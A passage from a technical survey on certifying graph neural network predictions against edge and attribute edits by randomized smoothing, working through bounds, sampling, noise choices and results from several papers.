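\rho(p)=\sum_{q<H}\pi'_q+\frac{p-\sum_{q<H}\pi_q}{\eta_H}.
$$

For example, suppose the attacker inserts one word and removes another, and the noise has p+ = 0.01 and p- = 0.6. There are three regions.

| q | Probability from x | Probability from x' | Ratio |
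|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.396 | 0.006 | 66 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.396 | 0.015 |

Suppose y wins 0.95 of the votes on x. In the worst case, 0.396 of this 0.95 lies in region 0 and contributes only 0.006 on the edited input. The remaining 0.554 lies in region 1 and counts in full. y's vote share on the edited input is therefore at least 0.006 + 0.554 = 0.560. This is above 0.5, so the prediction is certified for this pair of edits. Any vote share on x above 0.89 would also be enough.

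### Why the size of the graph drops out

These formulas do not depend on the number of nodes or attributes. Entries the attacker does not change cancel in the ratio, and their probabilities sum to 1 in π_q, so only the numbers of additions and deletions remain. The worst case always uses the full radii, so the bound also covers smaller attacks.

Earlier ways of grouping the outcomes took much more computation. Lee and colleagues grouped them by their distance from x and from x', which can produce (d + 1)² regions for d entries, or around 6 × 10¹³ for the adjacency matrix of Cora-ML. Grouping by q gives the same bound when p+ = p-, and on discretised ImageNet photographs it cut the calculation from four days to under a second. Wang, Jia and colleagues independently reduced the number of regions to 2d + 1 in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*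 (2021). Most of these regions are empty when the attacker makes only a few edits. Their certificate covers only edges and uses one flip probability.

Nodes with the same vote count have the same radii, so the defender can calculate the radii once for each count and reuse them. Graph size still affects the radii indirectly, through the votes. A p+ of 0.001 gives each node about three random neighbours in Cora-ML and about 20 in PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes. The extra noise edges can make f less consistent and so lower p.

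### Noise on both inputs

The derivation so far covers joint edits, provided A and F share the same flip probabilities and the same two radii. This suits most graphs poorly, since edges and words differ in sparsity and in how much noise they tolerate. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore gave each matrix its own two flip probabilities and its own pair of radii.

The regions for edges and words are calculated as before, with q counting edited edges and q' counting edited words. Because the noise on A is independent of the noise on F, the probabilities multiply, and so do the ratios:

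$$
\pi_{q,q'}=\pi^{A}_{q}\,\pi^{F}_{q'},\qquad \eta_{q,q'}=\eta^{A}_{q}\,\eta^{F}_{q'}.
$$

There are (r_a^A + r_d^A + 1)(r_a^F + r_d^F + 1) joint regions. A budget of three added edges and ten deleted words gives 4 × 11 = 44 regions, and setting all four radii to 100 gives only 40,401.

To continue the example, suppose the attacker also adds one edge, and the edge noise has p+ = 0.001 and p- = 0.8. The two edge regions and three word regions combine into six joint regions.

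| Edge region q | Word region q' | Probability from x | Probability from x' | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3956 | 0.0048 | 82.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5974 | 0.4784 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.0060 | 0.3168 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.1196 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.000006 | 0.0792 | 0.00008 |

The ratios no longer depend on a single count, so the algorithm has to sort the regions by ratio before filling them. With 95% of the votes, the joint bound is 0.449, which is too low to certify the prediction, although the same vote share would be enough for the two word edits alone (0.560) or the edge edit alone (0.761). At 99.5%, the joint bound rises to 0.569, because the worst-case classifier has used up the regions with high ratios and has to place each further vote in regions that are many times more probable under the edited input than under the original.

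The vote share in a joint certificate must come from copies with noise on both matrices. A share measured with noisy edges and clean attributes cannot be reused, because it does not reflect how f behaves when attributes change. A joint certificate therefore differs from one for structure alone, even when both attribute radii are zero. In the experiments of Bojchevski and colleagues, noise on both inputs led to slightly weaker certificates than noise on one.

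The product construction extends to more groups, such as several types of attribute with separate noise, but each new group multiplies the number of regions. The method also handles attributes with more than two values. The noise then changes a zero with probability p+ or a nonzero value with probability p-, replacing it with one of the other values at random. A noisy value can match x, x' or neither. For r edits there are 2r + 1 regions if p+ = p- and at most (r + 1)² otherwise, however many values the attribute can take.

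### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate the vote share p exactly, because that would mean running f on every possible noisy copy. The defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues set out a procedure that Bojchevski and colleagues also follow. For a joint certificate the steps are:

1. Draw a first sample of noisy copies, with noise on both A and F, and note the class y that f predicts most often. Bojchevski and colleagues used 1,000 copies.
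2. Draw a fresh and much larger sample of n copies, and count the number k that f assigns to y. They used a million.
3. Convert k into a lower bound on the true share, using the Clopper–Pearson formula below with a chosen error probability α. They used α = 0.01.
4. If the lower bound is 1/2 or less, abstain. Otherwise choose four radii, build the joint regions, sort them by ratio and fill them until their total probability under x reaches the lower bound.
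5. If the resulting ρ exceeds 1/2, the prediction has a certificate for those radii. Repeat with other radii to find the largest budgets that pass, and report them together with the class and the confidence level 1 − α.

The second sample has to be new because the class with the most votes in the first sample may lead partly by chance. Reusing those votes would then overstate the class's share.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the share at which k or more votes out of n would occur with probability exactly α. In terms of the beta distribution, it is

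$$
\underline{p}=B(\alpha;\ k,\ n-k+1),
$$

where B(α; u, w) is the α-quantile of the distribution with parameters u and w. For instance, about 990,230 votes out of a million give a lower bound of 0.99 at α = 0.01. Lee and colleagues proved that ρ(p) never falls as p rises, so using a lower bound for p can only make the certificate more cautious. The 2025 paper *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also recommends exact intervals such as this one. Approximate intervals can overestimate the share when it is close to 0 or 1, or when the sample is small.

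The error probability α comes from the random sampling. The lower bound is correct with probability at least 1 − α, and when it is correct, the guarantee holds against every attack within the budget. The error probability applies to each node separately, so if a defender certifies 1,000 nodes at α = 0.01, up to ten certificates may be wrong on average. To be 99% confident that all of them are correct, the defender can divide α by 1,000. Cohen and colleagues used a stricter α of 0.001 for images, with 100 copies to pick the class and 100,000 to estimate its share.

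Sampling takes up most of the computing time, and Bojchevski and colleagues described the need for so many copies as a weakness. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reduced the sampling needed by using confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the defender checks them. Sampling can therefore stop as soon as the answer for a given radius is clear. The paper also introduced a randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson interval that gives strictly stronger certificates. Both changes affect only the estimate of p, so they could be combined with the regions above.

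### More than two classes

A class can win without a majority. With seven classes, as in Cora, 40% of the votes may be enough if the rest are spread across the other classes. Requiring ρ to exceed 1/2 is therefore safe but sometimes too strict, because y needs a majority only when all the other votes go to a single class.

The multi-class version uses a lower bound on the share of y and an upper bound on the share of the runner-up class, both on noisy copies of x. To find the lowest share y can have on x', the algorithm fills regions for y from the highest ratio downwards, as before. To find the highest share the runner-up can have on x', it fills regions from the lowest ratio upwards. The prediction is certified if the lowest share of y is larger than the highest share of the runner-up. Wang and colleagues used the same comparison and proved that, for their noise, no larger radius can be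 certified without knowing more about f.

All the bounds have to hold at the same time. If each of C bounds fails with probability α, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as Cα. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by allowing each bound an error probability of only α/C. If class c receives k_c of the n votes, Wang and colleagues use

$$
\underline{p_y}=B\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{C};\ k_y,\ n-k_y+1\right),\qquad
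\overline{p_c}=B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{C};\ k_c+1,\ n-k_c\right)\ \text{ for } c\neq y.
$$

The runner-up's bound is the largest of the upper bounds, or one minus the lower bound for y if that is smaller.

With a large sample, the correction loosens the bounds only slightly. If there are seven classes and 990,000 of a million votes go to one class, its lower bound drops from about 0.98977 to 0.98970. On Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues found that the multi-class version certified more nodes at most radii, though the certified ratio was only 0.012 higher on average. The simpler version did better at the largest radii, probably because only nearly unanimous votes reach them. When every vote goes to y, the runner-up's upper bound equals one minus the lower bound for y, so the multi-class version gains nothing and the correction still loosens its bounds.

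### An example with deletion-only noise

The calculation is short enough to do by hand when the noise only deletes, so that p+ = 0. The numbers below come from Bojchevski and colleagues' formulas, not from experiments. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and each word with probability 0.9, and the lower bound on the vote share is p = 0.99.

The general ratio formula would now divide by zero, but the outcomes fall into three groups. Let U be the product of p- over the entries the attacker added, and D the product of p- over the entries the attacker deleted.

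| Noisy outcome | Probability from x | Probability from x' |
|---|---|---|
| All edited entries are 0 | D | U |
| At least one entry the attacker deleted is still 1 | 1 − D | 0 |
| At least one entry the attacker added is still 1 | 0 | 1 − U |

The clean and edited inputs can produce the same noisy copy only when all edited entries are 0. The worst classifier first spends its votes for y on the copies that x' cannot produce, and puts the rest in the shared group. This gives

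$$
\rho(p)=U\left(1-\frac{1-p}{D}\right),
$$

or 0 if p is below 1 − D.

Suppose an attack adds two edges and deletes ten words. The noise removes both new edges from 0.8² = 64% of the copies of the edited graph, and the votes on the other 36% are unknown. It removes all ten words from 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9% of the copies of the clean graph. In the worst case, the 1% of votes against y all fall within this 34.9%, making up 2.9% of the votes there. Class y therefore keeps at least 97.1% of the 64%, or 62.2% of the votes on the edited graph, so the prediction is certified.

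| Attack | U | D | Bound | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words deleted | 1 | 0.349 | 0.971 | Yes |
| 3 edges added | 0.512 | 1 | 0.507 | Yes |
| 2 edges added, 10 words deleted | 0.640 | 0.349 | 0.622 | Yes |
| 3 edges added, 10 words deleted | 0.512 | 0.349 | 0.497 | No |

Repeating the calculation for other budgets gives the whole certified region. The certificate holds if the attacker deletes up to 37 words without adding an edge, 34 with one added edge, 29 with two and eight with three. Even a unanimous vote can't certify the prediction against four added edges, because the noise removes all four from only 41% of the copies.

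The multi-class version can certify the prediction against the attack for which certification just failed. The runner-up may win every copy in which an added edge survives, plus its share of the common group, so its share on the edited graph is at most 1 − U + Uq/D, where q is now the upper bound on its share of the clean votes. If q is 0.005, with the other votes against y spread over further classes, the bound is 0.495. Class y keeps at least 0.497, so it still wins. This assumes that 0.99 is the lower bound for y after the Bonferroni correction.

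Such narrow margins matter when the smoothed classifier is used, because the defender also has to estimate g on the edited graph by sampling. After three added edges, the true share of y could be as low as 0.507. In a two-class problem, y would then fail to win a majority about a third of the time with 1,000 noisy copies, but almost never with a million. Cohen and colleagues suggest abstaining when the vote is too close, but warn that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can force the classifier to abstain often.

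The number of samples also limits the radii, however robust the model is. If all n samples are classified as y, the Clopper–Pearson bound is α^(1/n). At α = 0.01, this is 0.9954 for 1,000 samples and 0.999995 for a million. With the word noise above, a unanimous vote can certify at most 44 deleted words with 1,000 samples and 110 with a million. The Bonferroni correction for seven classes lowers the limit of 110 to 106. For added edges, the limit is three with either number of samples.

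## Choosing the noise, training the model and reading the results

The smoothing bound holds for any flip probabilities and any base classifier, but both affect how many predictions it certifies. Stronger noise makes the clean and edited graphs harder to tell apart, so the same vote share certifies more edits. It also destroys information the network needs, which lowers the vote share and the accuracy.

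### Why sparsity decides the noise

If the noise adds and deletes edges with the same probability, random edges outnumber the real ones in a sparse graph well before the noise deletes many real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that the 1% flip probability considered earlier would add about 79,000 edges to Cora-ML, or 39,500 if each pair of papers counts once. Five out of six edges in a noisy copy would then be random, even though the noise would delete only 1% of the real edges.

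Attributes tolerate only slightly more noise. The largest single flip probability that left a GCN reasonably accurate on Cora-ML was 0.1. At that level, a noisy copy keeps about 46 of a paper's 51 words and gains 283 random ones. The sparsity-aware noise from the earlier example, with p+ = 0.01 and p- = 0.6, adds only a tenth as many random words, so the real words make up a much larger share. The table gives the radii that Bojchevski and colleagues certified for attribute edits, averaged over all nodes.

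| Noise on the attributes | Mean deletion radius | Mean addition radius |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry flips with probability 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Ablation: 80% of entries hidden at random | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p+ = 0.01, p- = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p+ = 0.01, p- = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p+ = 0, p- = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

With uniform noise of 0.1, even a unanimous vote of a million copies certifies at most five flips, by the formulas of the previous section. Deletion-only noise, in the last row, gives the largest deletion radius but can't certify more than three added words, the same limit as for added edges in the previous section's example. The radii for additions and deletions are averaged separately, so a mean of 9.99 deletions and 3.38 additions doesn't mean that the typical prediction survives both together.

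Later work often kept the same settings. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) fixed p+ at 0.01 for attributes to preserve sparsity and varied only the deletion probability, from 0.1 to 0.95. For edges, the right p+ also depends on the size of the graph, because the number of random neighbours grows with the number of nodes. Bojchevski and colleagues could use p+ = 0.2 and p- = 0.4 on MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds that the model classifies as whole graphs, and still certify a large share of them against edge edits. A p+ of 0.2 adds about three random bonds per atom in a molecule with 18 atoms, but it would add about 560 random neighbours per paper in Cora-ML.

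### Training on noisy copies

A network trained only on clean graphs usually fails on noisy ones. *CiDer* (Liang, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer GCN on the clean Cora graph and tested it with noise that deleted about two thirds of the edges and words. This GCN classified 17% of the papers correctly, while one trained with the same noise reached 75%.

The defender also applies the noise during training, fitting the network to predict the correct labels on noisy copies of the graph. The proof holds however the defender trains the network. On Cora-ML, noisy training certified more nodes than clean training at every setting Bojchevski and colleagues tried. They also tested a more elaborate method that had worked for images, in which the training loss depends on the average prediction over up to 100 noisy copies. Using one copy per step worked best, though the differences were small.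 They suggested that graphs differ from images because a single random edit to a graph can change the predictions for many nodes.

Noise on attributes barely reduces accuracy. In the same experiments it even improved on the unsmoothed GCN, probably because it works like dropout, a common training technique that hides random parts of the input so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. Clean accuracy varied by at most two percentage points across the attribute settings tested. Noise on edges lowered accuracy steadily. According to *AuditVotes*, an edge p+ of 0.1 is enough to push clean accuracy below 50%.

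Raising the flip probabilities certifies fewer nodes at small radii but makes larger radii reachable. The defender must choose one setting to deploy, since each defines a different smoothed classifier. If a paper reports its best deletion radius under one kind of noise and its best addition radius under another, the two guarantees belong to different classifiers.

### The 2020 results

Bojchevski and colleagues tested three architectures on Cora-ML and PubMed: the GCN; the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; and APPNP, which predicts from each node's own attributes and then spreads the predictions by personalised PageRank. They trained on 20 labelled papers per class and certified each prediction with a million noisy copies at 99% confidence. Certifying all the Cora-ML test nodes took less than 25 minutes, or about half a second per node.

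Of the three architectures, GAT was the most robust to attribute edits and APPNP was the most robust to edge edits. All three were easier to certify against attribute edits than against edge edits, and added edges were the hardest to certify against. The paper concludes that none of the models is really robust, especially to changes in structure.

Deletion-only noise considerably increased the share of nodes certified against deleted edges. These certificates also help against edges added before the defender sees the graph, which matters because attackers usually find it easier to add edges. If an attacker has added three edges, the clean graph is three deletions away from the one the defender sees. A certificate for three deletions therefore proves that the smoothed classifier gives the same prediction on both graphs. The defender only needs to know how many edges could be false, not which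 ones.

The 2020 paper also compared smoothing with the 2019 certificates. Smoothing certified slightly more nodes than the method of Zügner and Günnemann against attribute deletions, but fewer against additions. In a test on 50 nodes, it did much better than the method of Bojchevski and Günnemann against edge deletions. These comparisons involve different classifiers, because the older methods certify the original network and smoothing certifies the majority vote.

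### Reading the joint heatmaps

For the joint experiment on Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues set p+ to 0.00002 for both inputs, and p- to 0.4 for edges and 0.6 for attributes. With these settings, the noise is almost all deletion. A noisy copy of the graph loses about 3,200 of the 7,981 edges and gains about 79. It also loses 60% of its words, while only about one paper in 18 gains a random word.

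The paper's appendix shows the results in a grid of heatmaps, each varying two of the four radii and setting the other two to zero. Darker cells mean the certificate covers more nodes. Four of the six possible pairs combine an edge radius with an attribute radius, so they show protection against changes to both. For example, the cell for five deleted edges and five deleted words gives the share of papers whose predictions stay the same under any attack within both limits.

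At these settings, the formulas require a vote share above 0.995 to certify a prediction against five deleted edges alone, and above 0.961 for five deleted words alone. Certifying against both together requires a share above 0.9996, which explains why the certified radii in the joint experiment were modest.

No chart covers an attacker who makes three or four kinds of edit. The pairwise charts give an upper limit on the share of nodes certified against such an attacker, because allowing more edits can never increase that share. If a chart shows 30% for one added edge and five deleted words, then at most 30% of nodes, and possibly far fewer, have a certificate when the attacker may also delete an edge.

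The paper is inconsistent about whether additions or deletions are easier to certify. The main text describes certificates against additions as especially hard to obtain, while the appendix describes additions as easier than deletions. The claim in the appendix must be a mistake, because additions are far harder to certify under the formulas at these flip probabilities.

### Why added edges are the hardest case

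Suppose the attacker adds one edge. Under the joint experiment's edge noise, that edge appears in 0.002% of noisy copies of the clean graph and 60% of noisy copies of the attacked graph. A million noisy copies of the clean graph therefore include only about 20 with the edge, and the defender has to rely on those 20 for evidence of how the classifier behaves on most noisy copies of the attacked graph.

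| Noisy copy | Probability from the clean graph | Probability from the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new edge | 0.99998 | 0.4 |
| With the new edge | 0.00002 | 0.6 |

The worst-case classifier votes for the predicted class y on copies without the edge first. Winning all of them secures only 0.4 of the votes on the attacked graph. The remaining 0.1 has to come from copies with the edge, where each unit of probability on the clean graph counts 0.6/0.00002 = 30,000 times on the attacked one. The two-class bound exceeds one half when

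$$
0.4+30{,}000\,(p-0.99998)>0.5,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>0.9999833.
$$

The defender must also allow for sampling error. If seven of a million copies vote for another class, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at 99% confidence is 0.9999840, which is just high enough, but with eight it falls to 0.9999826, which is too low. The multi-class test that Bojchevski and colleagues used is slightly less strict. With seven classes, it still certifies the edge after eight votes against the top class if no other class receives more than two.

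The same calculation for other attacks, again with the two-class bound, shows how lopsided these settings are.

| Attack on the edges | Vote share needed | Dissenting votes allowed in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 deleted | 0.80 | about 199,000 |
| 5 deleted | 0.9949 | about 4,950 |
| 1 added | 0.999983 | 7 |
| 2 added | 0.999988 | 4 |
| 3 added | 0.9999999992 | a million copies are not enough |

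Three added edges would require a unanimous vote of nearly six billion copies.

Much of this difficulty comes from the choice of p-. If the noise deletes edges with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, it removes the new edge from most copies of the attacked graph, and the required vote share for one addition falls from 0.999983 to 0.833. But the average paper then keeps only 2.3 of its neighbours instead of 3.4. Raising p- also quickly becomes impractical as the number of added edges grows, because more than half of the copies must have all of those edges removed. For ten added edges, that takes a deletion probability above 0.93, which leaves most papers with no neighbours.

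The models' real weakness also plays a part. Most papers have few links, so an attacker can often change a prediction by linking a paper to a few others from the wrong class. The extent of this weakness varies by architecture. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) summarised certificates on Cora-ML with a score that adds up the certified share over increasing radii. A GCN scored 0.21 for added edges and 4.42 for deleted ones, while APPNP scored 0.39 and 4.61.

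The other way to certify additions is to raise p+, so that random edges hide the attacker's. With p+ = 0.2 and p- = 0.6, a vote share of about 0.978 certifies 20 added edges. But this gives each paper 560 random neighbours, and an ordinary GCN can't distinguish the two or three real ones from them. Two later methods are meant to clean up each noisy copy before the network classifies it.

### Rewiring the noisy graph

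*AuditVotes* adds two steps to the 2020 method. The first is augmentation, which rewires each noisy copy by comparing the attributes of its nodes. It removes edges between papers that are too dissimilar and adds missing edges between papers that are very similar. The thresholds depend on how many edges the noise should add and delete on average. The best of the three similarity measures tested, SimAug, averages several cosine similarities, each with its own learned weights for the words. It learns these weights by distinguishing linked from unlinked pairs of papers in the training graph.

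The second step filters out votes in which the network has low confidence. The table gives certified accuracy on Cora-ML from the version published in November 2026, which used 10,000 noisy copies and a 99.9% confidence level.

| Noise and method | 0 edits | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deleted edges (p+ = 0, p- = 0.8)** | | | | |
| Noise alone | 78.1% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 48.8% |
| With rewiring | 79.3% | 70.4% | 66.0% | 61.4% |
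| With rewiring and filter | 81.1% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 66.7% |
| **Added edges (p+ = 0.2, p- = 0.6)** | | | | |
| Noise alone | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| With rewiring | 75.0% | 72.7% | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| With rewiring and filter | 75.2% | 72.6% | 72.0% | 71.3% |

The paper reports an improvement of 409% for 20 added edges, but this figure isn't very informative because it compares 71.3% with the 14% of a GCN that had already collapsed. With seven classes, a model would score roughly 14% by giving every node the same label, and the GCN's accuracy doesn't change with the radius. The certified accuracy of 71.3% is more impressive, because it is far beyond anything the 2020 settings allow for that many added edges.

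The proof remains valid with the rewiring step because rewiring happens after the noise is added. The rewiring and the network together count as one base classifier, and the bound holds for any base classifier. Under this threat model the attacker can't change attributes, so the similarities stay the same on the attacked graph, and the defender can calculate them once. The whole run on Cora-ML took about nine minutes with SimAug, slightly less than without it, because the rewired graphs were sparser.

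*AuditVotes* presents a theorem that any filter preserves the certificate, but the proof is invalid. It uses the probabilities of the regions among all noisy copies, while the vote counts only the copies that pass the filter. A small example with p+ = 0.2 and p- = 0.6 shows how the argument can fail. Suppose all copies containing a particular new edge vote for class B, and all copies without it vote for class A. The filter keeps every copy with the new edge. It keeps a copy without the new edge only if one particular real edge is missing, which happens 60% of the time.

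| | Counted votes for A | Counted votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.20 | A, with 70.6% |
| Graph with the new edge | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.40 | B, with 52.6% |

For one added edge, the theorem gives A at least 52.9% of the votes and B at most 47.1%, so it certifies A even though B wins. A simple repair is to count the discarded copies as abstentions and measure each class's share among all copies. This makes the bound valid but the shares smaller. Until someone recalculates the results this way, only the rows without the filter are proven guarantees.

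*AuditVotes* covers only edge edits, but its results rely heavily on the attributes. In the original Cora-ML graph, 85% of edges link papers from the same class. Noise with p+ = 0.2 reduces this to 17%, and SimAug's rewiring then raises it to 92%. An attacker who could also edit words would therefore influence which edges the rewiring keeps or adds. A joint certificate is possible in principle if the defender also adds noise to the attributes before the rewiring. But the defender would then have to recalculate the similarities for every noisy copy, and noisy words would make them less reliable.

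### Removing noise from edges and attributes

Liang and colleagues add noise to both the edges and the node attributes. They clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to recover data from noisy versions. The model's noise has the same form as in the 2020 method. If m is the share of ones in a matrix and β is the strength of the noise, then p+ = βm and p- = β(1 − m), so a sparse matrix gets few additions. In one denoising step, the model predicts the clean attributes and then uses them to predict the clean edges. An ordinary classifier, trained only on clean data, labels the result.

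The defender needs no access to the classifier's training, and one diffusion model can serve several classifiers and noise levels. Liang and colleagues compared the clean accuracy of this approach with that of the 2020 method, using the same noise on both inputs.

| Graph and classifier | 2020 method | With diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, one-layer GCN | 75% | 82% |
| Cora-ML, one-layer GCN | 79% | 79% |
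| Cora-ML, APPNP | 77% | 85% |
| PubMed, one-layer GCN | 63% | 77% |
| PubMed, one-layer GAT | 48% | 78% |

The gains were largest on PubMed, where the older method lost the most accuracy. On Cora-ML, certified accuracy was also higher than with the 2020 method, whether noise was added to one input or to both. The diffusion model slows certification because it has to process every noisy copy.

The certificate has the same four radii as the 2020 certificate, so it covers changes to edges and attributes at once. However, the published joint heatmaps vary the two radii of one matrix while keeping both radii of the other at zero. They show how much adding noise to both inputs worsens the results, but not how many nodes are certified against an attack on edges and attributes together.

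Removing the noise keeps the proof valid for the same reason as rewiring does, because the diffusion model and the classifier together form the base classifier. But to save time, Liang and colleagues cut out the target's neighbourhood before they add the noise. An attacker who links the target to a distant paper therefore brings that paper into the extracted graph, with all its words and possibly its own neighbours. The certificate counts this as one added edge, although the input to the noise has changed in many more places. Even when the noise deletes the new edge, the extra paper is still present, and the diffusion model may link it to the target again. The proof doesn't address this case. Adding noise to the full graph before cutting out the neighbourhood would fix this but take longer.

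In 2026, Ma and colleagues applied smoothing to networks whose attributes come from language models. An attack had already poisoned the edges of the training graph, so the certificates cover only further edits. With their 10,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 0.9997. Liang and colleagues also used 10,000 copies, but at 99% confidence, which lowers the highest possible bound to 0.9995. Neither bound is high enough to certify a single added edge at the settings of the 2020 joint experiment, so radii from different studies are comparable only if the noise, the number of copies and the confidence level match.

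## Adding noise to whole nodes and messages

An attacker who takes over a node can rewrite all of its attributes, which is far more edits than the certificates described so far can usually cover. Noise on whole nodes avoids this problem because, if it blanks a node or cuts it off from the target, the number of attributes the attacker changed on that node no longer matters.

### Intercepting messages

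*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to message passing. The noise deletes each edge with probability p_d and blanks each node with probability p_a. Blanking replaces all of a node's attributes with a fixed placeholder, which the network learns during training. A blanked node keeps its edges and still passes on what it receives from its neighbours. The smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over the noisy copies, as before.

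The attacker may rewrite the attributes of up to r nodes in any way, while the edges stay fixed. Let Δ be the probability that the attributes of at least one controlled node reach the target. When none do, the base classifier gives the target the same class on the clean and the edited graph, so the attack can change at most a share Δ of the votes. In the worst case, the predicted class y wins all of these votes before the attack and loses them all to the runner-up c afterwards. The prediction therefore has a certificate if

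$$
p_y-\Delta>p_c+\Delta .
$$

As before, the defender uses sampling to estimate a lower bound on p_y and an upper bound on p_c. In the simpler two-class test, p_y − Δ must exceed 1/2. Unlike the 2020 method, this certificate depends on the graph around the target and on the number of message-passing rounds.

### Distance one and distance two

Scholten and colleagues used p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794 on Cora-ML with a two-layer network. Suppose the attacker controls one neighbour of the target, and no other route connects the two. The neighbour's attributes reach the target only if the noise leaves them in place (probability 1 − p_a = 0.206) and keeps the edge (probability 1 − p_d = 0.69). Then Δ = 0.206 × 0.69 = 0.142, so the predicted class needs 64.2% of the votes in the two-class test.

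If the controlled node is two edges away, both edges must survive for its message to reach the target, so Δ = 0.206 × 0.69² = 0.098, and 59.8% of the votes are enough. A node three edges away cannot reach the target in two rounds, so its Δ is zero.

Several routes may connect a controlled node w to the target v. If P is the set of routes that visit no node twice and are no longer than the number of rounds, and |q| is the number of edges on route q, then

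$$
\Delta_w\le(1-p_a)\left[1-\prod_{q\in P}\left(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\right)\right].
$$

The product bounds the probability that every route is broken. For r controlled nodes, the defender doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose, and so takes the r largest values of Δ_w in the receptive field:

$$
\Delta\le 1-\prod_{i=1}^{r}(1-\Delta_i).
$$

No vote share is high enough to certify a prediction once Δ reaches 1/2, which limits how many controlled nodes a certificate can cover. The table applies the formulas to the same noise.

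| Controlled node | Δ | Vote share needed for one | Most nodes of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.206 | 70.6% | 1 |
| Neighbour, one route | 0.142 | 64.2% | 4 |
| Two edges away, one route | 0.098 | 59.8% | 6 |
| Two edges away, two routes | 0.149 | 64.9% | 4 |
| Two edges away, five routes | 0.198 | 69.8% | 3 |

A node's distance from the target makes it less dangerous only when few paths connect the two. A node two edges from the target that shares two neighbours with it is slightly more dangerous than a neighbour connected to the target by a single edge. Certificates are therefore weaker in dense parts of the graph, where the attacker also has more nodes to choose from.

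The bound for several nodes treats their routes as independent, so it is slightly conservative when routes share an edge. If two controlled nodes both reach the target through the same neighbour, the bound is 0.187 and the exact value is 0.182. An attacker would usually choose nodes with separate routes anyway.

### Which edge edits it allows

The main certificate does not cover edge edits made alongside attribute changes, so it is not a joint certificate. If the attacker also links a controlled node to the target, blanking that node no longer hides the attack, because the node still sends its placeholder along the new edge. Only deleting the edge hides the attack, so noisy copies of the original and attacked graphs differ with probability 0.69. Because this is above 1/2, no vote share is high enough to certify the prediction.

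Scholten and colleagues note that edge deletion can also protect against inserted or deleted nodes if the defender knows their edges. A defender who suspects that one node in the observed graph is fake can list all its routes to the target. Blanking doesn't help here either, so the factor 1 − p_a disappears from the formula. With p_d = 0.31, a fake neighbour has a Δ of 0.69, which rules out a certificate. A fake node two edges away has a Δ of 0.476, so the prediction needs 97.6% of the votes for a certificate. For a GCN, the defender should also count routes one edge longer, because a fake node changes its neighbours' link counts, which the network uses to scale messages.

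### Accuracy and sampling

In the main experiments, Scholten and colleagues kept the test nodes out of training, drew 3,000 noisy copies for each certificate and averaged over five random splits. With the noise above, a smoothed GAT that had a skip connection classified 79% of Cora-ML test papers correctly. The skip connection passes the target node's own attributes to the output without blanking them, which improves accuracy but removes the guarantee against an attacker who controls the target itself.

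Many of the paper's comparisons also assume that the attacker controls only nodes two edges away. On Cora-ML and Citeseer, another citation network, deleting edges and blanking nodes together gave the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness to these attacks. On PubMed, deleting edges alone was better. Removing about 8% of Cora-ML's edges before certification left fewer routes through the graph, which made the certificates considerably stronger. Accuracy was 80% after the removal. This result assumes that the attacker acts after the edges are removed and cannot influence which edges are chosen.

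Heavy blanking lowers accuracy. With blanking alone, Δ = 1 − p_a^r, so a certificate for ten nodes needs p_a above 0.933. At that level, the network must classify most papers from placeholders and the words of a few neighbours. On ogbn-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers in 40 classes, a smoothed GCN reached only 53% accuracy with p_a = 0.8 and p_d = 0.3, even with the skip connection.

These certificates need far fewer samples than the 2020 method. On Cora-ML, 2,000 noisy copies were enough and took 17 seconds, compared with up to 25 minutes for a million copies. A unanimous vote of 2,000 copies gives a lower bound of 0.9977 at 99% confidence. More copies could raise this bound by at most 0.23 percentage points, which is much less than a Δ of 10 or 20 points. In the 2020 joint experiment, by contrast, a few dissenting votes in a million could change whether an added edge was certified.

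The guarantee is still probabilistic, but with 2,000 copies, lowering the error probability from 5% to 0.01% barely changed the share of nodes certified. Scholten and colleagues also describe an exact version that keeps a fixed number of nodes in the receptive field and deletes the rest. It groups the possible selections by which nodes remain connected to the target and classifies each group once. This removes the sampling error, but the number of groups can be very large when the receptive field is big.

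### Adding noise to some of the nodes

Blanking protects against any rewriting of a node, which is more than the defender needs if the attacker can change only some of the node's words. For this case, Scholten and colleagues' *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* selects each node with probability p and adds ordinary noise only to the attributes of the selected nodes. An extra column in the attribute matrix marks the selected nodes, so the network can distinguish intact attributes from noisy ones.

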